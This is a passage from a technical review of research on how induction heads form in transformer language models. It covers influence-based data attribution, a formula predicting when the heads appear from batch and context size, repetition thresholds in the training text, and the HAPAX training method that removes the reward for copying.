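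In the networks that switched, the motion strategy weakened only after the switch. Their average motion gate was still about 0.5 at the switch, the same as in the other networks, and fell to 0.2 by the end of training. Color had made motion partly redundant, and the penalty then shrank the motion gate. The mechanism consists of two factors that depend on each other and a constant force that holds one of them down. Löwe and colleagues argue that it needs no separate restructuring process.

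The earlier solution could still influence the switch, because a weaker motion strategy leaves more error to open the color gate. Before color became useful, the networks that later switched were right on 58% of the hard trials, compared with 64% for the others.

### Why removing an easier solution can help or hurt

Removing an easier solution sped up the circuit's formation in the Markov chains but slowed it in Omniglot. It also caused problems in Reddy's item-label task.

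| Task | Possible outputs | Easier solution removed | Effect on the induction circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov chains | 2 | Counting tokens | Forms much faster |
| Items with fixed labels | 8 | Choosing any label in the sequence | Forms in only two of six networks |
| Omniglot with permanent labels | 12,800 | Remembering labels | Long plateau |

One possible reason for the difference is that the easier solutions train the output-copy step. Losing this training may hardly matter with two symbols, because there is so little to learn about copying, but it could matter a great deal with thousands of labels. In the clamping experiments, adding labels slowed output copying in particular. If so, in a language model with tens of thousands of tokens, an early solution is more likely to help the circuit form than to hinder it.

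The three tasks differ in many other ways, so the number of outputs may not be the reason. A better test would supply the output-copy step from the start and then remove the easier solution. If the easier solution helps only by training that step, removing it should no longer delay the circuit's formation. If it also hinders the circuit's formation, removing it should make the circuit form sooner than the extra error alone can explain.

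## What the training data contributes

A sudden change in a model might have a sudden cause in its training text, such as a series of unusually repetitive documents. Or ordinary text may push the model toward the circuit throughout training, and the change may be sudden because of how the model learns. Changing the task for a whole training run, as in the Markov chains that made token frequencies useless, can't show which explanation is right. Researchers also have to find out which pieces of text build the circuit and whether it matters when the model trains on them.

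### Bursts and rare items

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) started this line of research with *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They trained transformers on sequences of eight labeled Omniglot images followed by one to label. Each class of image kept the same label throughout training, so a network could memorize it. In "bursty" sequences, the final image's class also appeared three times among the eight, so a network could find the label in the context instead. A higher proportion of bursty sequences made the networks better at using labels from the context and worse at memorizing. Having more classes, each rarer, had the same effect. Natural language is also bursty, because a rare name often appears several times in one document and then not again for a long time. When a few classes were very common and most were rare, in roughly the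 proportions of words in natural language, a network could both memorize labels and use the context. A stronger skew reduced its use of context.

### Tracing a head back to its training text

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) looked for the training text that causes induction heads to form. They retrained four Pythia language models with 14 to 160 million parameters and estimated how much a chosen head would improve if a given training sequence were given slightly more weight.

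Let L(z) be the loss on a sequence z, and let f measure how well the head works. A gradient step on z moves the weights in the direction −∇L(z), which changes f in proportion to −∇f · ∇L(z). The influence score adds a correction:

influence(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The matrix H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Its inverse shrinks movement in sharply curved directions, where the rest of the training data would pull the weights back. The full matrix is far too large to compute, so Chen and colleagues approximated it and used only the head's own weights. For f, they gave the model repeated random tokens and measured how much the head raised the logit of the correct next token. The score therefore covers both the match step and the output-copy step.

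They then tested the scores by retraining. When they ignored the gradients of the most influential sequences (at most about 10% of those in the period studied), the head formed later or was weaker. Training on extra copies of these sequences made it form sooner. Doing the same with randomly chosen sequences made little difference. The heads eventually reached similar scores in all cases, so the selected sequences affected how quickly the heads formed more than their final scores.

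Many of the most influential sequences were highly repetitive, such as XML files, computer code, LaTeX, database records and a meaningless string that repeated "Aczg". The top 10% of sequences accounted for up to half of the total influence. Repetition doesn't fully explain this influence, because adding other sequences with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens helped less.

### No trigger in the formation window

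In the 14-million-parameter model, the induction head formed between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and Chen and colleagues scored every sequence from that period for influence. The influential sequences were spread evenly across the period, even though the induction score jumped. They then replaced the influential sequences from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential sequences from steps 1,000 to 1,100, 1,300 to 1,400 or 1,900 to 2,000. All three sets worked better than random replacements. The head's score also kept rising noticeably when they masked the gradients of a random 95% of the sequences.

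Chen and colleagues conclude that induction heads form by steady accumulation. Once the model has seen enough tokens, the phase change happens by itself, and influential text makes it happen sooner.

The experiments support the conclusion that there is no trigger within this window. The swaps are the best evidence, because the even spread of scores could occur even if the text's real effect changed during training. Pythia's training text is shuffled, so XML and code appear at about the same rate throughout. If every sequence is scored against the same set of weights, as in the published algorithm, the scores should be evenly spread too.

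But both the scores and the replacement sequences start at step 1,000, so something unusual in the earlier text could have prepared the model without showing up in this analysis. A single document is still unlikely to have triggered the phase change, since the small models that Olsson and colleagues retrained on internet books went through it as well.

The claim about accumulating tokens is weaker. Masking 95% of the sequences removes most of the tokens but none of the weight updates. About 51 of the 1,024 sequences in each batch still contribute, and the Adam optimizer largely keeps the updates from shrinking. If the onset depended on the number of tokens, masking should have nearly stopped progress. The model had trained on full batches for at least 1,000 steps before the masking began, so the test doesn't show that 5% of the text would have been enough from the start.

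### Predicting when the circuit appears

If the onset depended only on the number of tokens, it would come at the same token count in every run. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that it doesn't. They trained GPT-2-style models with 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, varying the batch size B (the number of sequences per update) and the context size C (the number of tokens per sequence). To locate the onset, they fitted three connected straight lines to each model's best prefix-matching score and took the point where the first line met the second. With six public Pythia models added, they had 35 models and fitted

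updates before onset = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

The number of parameters made no significant difference. Multiplying both sides by B × C gives the number of tokens:

tokens before onset = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

Both fitted exponents in the first formula are between 0 and 1. If both were 0, the transition would always come after the same number of updates, and if both were 1, it would always come after the same number of tokens. With the fitted values, doubling the batch size means the transition takes about 23% fewer updates but about 55% more tokens.

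The researchers repeated six of the settings with three random seeds each. The table compares the average onset with the formula's prediction.

| Batch size | Context size | Updates, observed | Updates, predicted | Tokens, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 16,000 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 6,800 | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 2,900 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 1,900 | 94 million |
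| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 1,350 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 810 | 426 million |

The onset ranges from 21 million to 426 million tokens, so there is no single threshold. The predictions are good, but have errors of up to about 40%.

Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed tokens. This overstates how well the formula predicts, because it was calculated on the same models used for the fit and because B and C appear on both sides of the comparison. In a fairer test, they fitted the formula to 80% of the models and predicted the rest, repeating this five times. The formula explained 77% to 93% of the variation in the models left out. Even this tests only how well the formula fills gaps among the conditions studied, because a model left out of the fit could closely resemble one included in it. The six Pythia models, for example, all had the same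 batch and context sizes.

For Pythia's settings, the formula puts the onset at about 400 updates, or 0.86 billion tokens. This agrees reasonably well with Pythia 1B, whose strongest induction head formed mostly between 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens. But in the 14-million-parameter Pythia model that Chen and colleagues studied, the steep rise began at around 1,200 updates. That model is smaller than any used to fit the formula, so the onset may depend on size in very small models.

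The savings also shrink as batches and contexts grow. Doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens saved about 11% of the updates, while the formula predicts 35%. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that a larger batch helps by making the gradient less noisy, and that this benefit runs out. Very long contexts might delay the onset because they make the right token harder to find, as in the item-label derivation.

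Noise can also explain why the exponent for batch size is neither 0 nor 1. When the useful gradient is weak compared with the noise, Adam's progress per update is roughly proportional to their ratio. Averaging over B sequences reduces the noise by a factor of √B, which would give an exponent of 0.5. The six repeated settings gave 0.47 on average, and the full set gave 0.37. The match is rough, but it is consistent with a plateau where the learning signal is present but obscured by noise, and with the masking experiment. By the formula, a batch 20 times smaller needs about three times as many updates but only 15% as many tokens.

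### How much repetition is enough

The amount of repetition affected the circuit differently from batch size. Aoyama and colleagues selected 64-token passages to vary the share that contained a repeated pair of tokens. More repetition made the prefix-matching score rise faster but had no significant effect on when the rise began. The rise did tend to start earlier with more repetition (correlation −0.64), and with so few runs, an effect on timing is still possible.

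To control repetition more precisely, they defined two quantities. Frequency is the share of positions where a token has appeared before. Reliability is how often a repeated token is followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of those four, A and E, are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

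The researchers generated text from the word-pair statistics of English, set the two quantities to chosen values in the second half of each sequence, and trained 60 models. Induction heads formed only above a boundary that they fitted as

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

On this curve, the predicted prefix-matching score is 0.5. Reaching that score requires a reliability of about 89% at a frequency of 1%, 37% at 10%, and 16% at 90%. Frequency and reliability aren't interchangeable. Induction heads formed at a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 90%, but not with the values reversed, even though the text contained just as many repeated pairs. This makes sense, because every time A returns without B, copying B makes the prediction worse.

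Ordinary web text falls below this boundary. In 64-token passages from the researchers' own training text, the average frequency was 0.17 and the average reliability was 0.07, whereas the formula requires a reliability of about 0.30. Induction heads still formed on that text, probably because of burstiness. The generated text used the same rates for every token, while natural text concentrates its repetition in certain words and documents, where copying is correct far more often than average. The influence scores are also concentrated in a minority of sequences.

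Other properties of the text mattered mainly near the boundary. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, models trained on artificial text formed induction heads only if the text had skewed token frequencies, categories of similar tokens, and tokens that each depended on the one before.

### Taking away the reward for copying

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* describes a training method called HAPAX, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The model still reads every token, but HAPAX leaves a token out of the training loss if that token and the one before it have already appeared together in the context. In "Mrs Dursley met Mrs Dursley", the second "Dursley" doesn't count towards the loss, but the second "Mrs" does because "met Mrs" is new.

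The researchers trained two models with a billion parameters, one normally and one with HAPAX, on 41.7 billion tokens of the Pile. HAPAX left out 31.7% of the predictions.

| Measure | Ordinary model | HAPAX model |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing repeated random tokens, step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Heads with a prefix-matching score above 0.8 | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Picking the first of three listed words | 94.9% | 19.1% |
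| 34 tasks that ask for more than copying | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same 34 tasks, with the answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Leaving out the same number of predictions at random barely affected copying, which was 93.5% accurate at step 5,000. The loss of copying was therefore due to which predictions HAPAX removed. In the ordinary model, many heads' prefix-matching scores rose suddenly, while the one strong head in the HAPAX model developed gradually over 1,800 steps.

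HAPAX penalizes copying as well as removing the reward for it. If B followed A earlier in the text and follows it again, the prediction of B doesn't count toward the training loss. After a repeated A, a prediction counts only when something new follows, so copying B is always wrong. In the terms Aoyama and colleagues use, the text that counts has zero reliability. This probably explains why six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered the probability of the token they attended to, compared with two in the ordinary model.

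The 34 tasks, each presented with five worked examples, included translating words, naming capitals and putting verbs into the past tense. Both models acquired these abilities at about the same point in training. The HAPAX model scored higher when the examples never contained the answer. But it had been trained not to copy, and copying from the examples can only hurt in that test, so the higher score doesn't necessarily mean it had learned the tasks better. In sentiment classification, where the right label usually appears in the examples, the ordinary model scored 64.6% and the HAPAX model 17.4%.

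Most of the jump in the in-context learning score seems to come from copying. The ordinary model's score suddenly improved, while the HAPAX model's score got worse. On texts where copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token, the ordinary model's score showed no sudden change and did not differ significantly from the HAPAX model's. The induction circuit therefore accounts for a large improvement on repeated text, but many few-shot abilities can develop without its sudden appearance.

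Chen and colleagues found that changing the training text moved induction scores and in-context learning scores together. They present this as causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning generally. But they used nearly the same in-context learning score, so it too would mostly measure copying.

HAPAX didn't remove induction entirely. By the end of training, accuracy on repeated random tokens was a relative 66% lower than in the ordinary model. A stricter version also left out near-repetitions, such as the same word with and without a leading space. It cut this accuracy by 89%, but the average on the 34 tasks fell to 10.9%, or 12.8% with the answers kept out of the examples. This version left out over half the predictions, so the drop in the task average could come from losing other useful training. The remaining copying might support some of the few-shot abilities.

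Part of the remaining induction may come from the starting weights. The researchers took the output of an early layer containing previous-token heads, from step 5,000 of the ordinary run, and inserted it into the same network at its random starting weights. The highest prefix-matching score in the later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded most were among the five strongest induction heads at the end of ordinary training. Some heads therefore slightly favor the match step before any training, and show it once they receive the previous-token records. This tendency is still far from a working circuit, and it mostly remained so in the HAPAX model, whose training text penalized copying.

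### Steady text and a sudden circuit

If the training text exerts steady pressure toward forming the circuit, the sudden transition must come from the model. Parts that depend on each other can cause such a transition, as in the three-part product model.

A threshold inside a single part, like the one in Zucchet and colleagues' simplified attention layer, would produce the same observable behavior. So would the slow displacement of an earlier solution. Influential text is supplied evenly, which is evidence against a trigger in the data but doesn't favor any of these explanations over the others.

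Steady text doesn't necessarily have a steady effect, either. Lee and colleagues derive why one training example's influence on another could peak during a transition. Suppose a model is divided between an old and a new solution, with probability π on the new one. The link between the losses on two examples then includes the term

π × (1 − π) × (difference in loss on the first example) × (difference in loss on the second)

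where each difference is between the two solutions. The factor π × (1 − π) is 0.25 when the solutions are equally likely and only 0.09 when π is 0.1 or 0.9. The examples on which the two solutions disagree most therefore gain the most influence at the transition.

Lee and colleagues tested the idea in a small linear network that learned the features of animals and plants. The set of examples stayed the same, but their effects changed during training. Training on "dog" helped the network with "sparrow" while it was learning to separate animals from plants, then hurt when it began to separate mammals from birds. Removing an example for a short period did the most damage when its influence was at its peak.

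Chen and colleagues swapped text from different stages of training into the same hundred steps. This showed that the text was interchangeable, but not that its timing was irrelevant. A test of timing would insert the same sequences at different points, including early in the plateau.

Their influence scores could also help separate the explanations. Each score is the sum of one part for the head's query and key weights, one for its value weights and one for its output weights. Researchers could track each part for a fixed set of sequences from the plateau through the onset. If the circuit's parts depend on each other, the query and key part of the score should grow as the previous-token records and the output-copy step improve. To look for displacement, researchers could replace f with a measure of the head's earlier role and check whether the text that builds the induction head also weakens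 that role before the onset.
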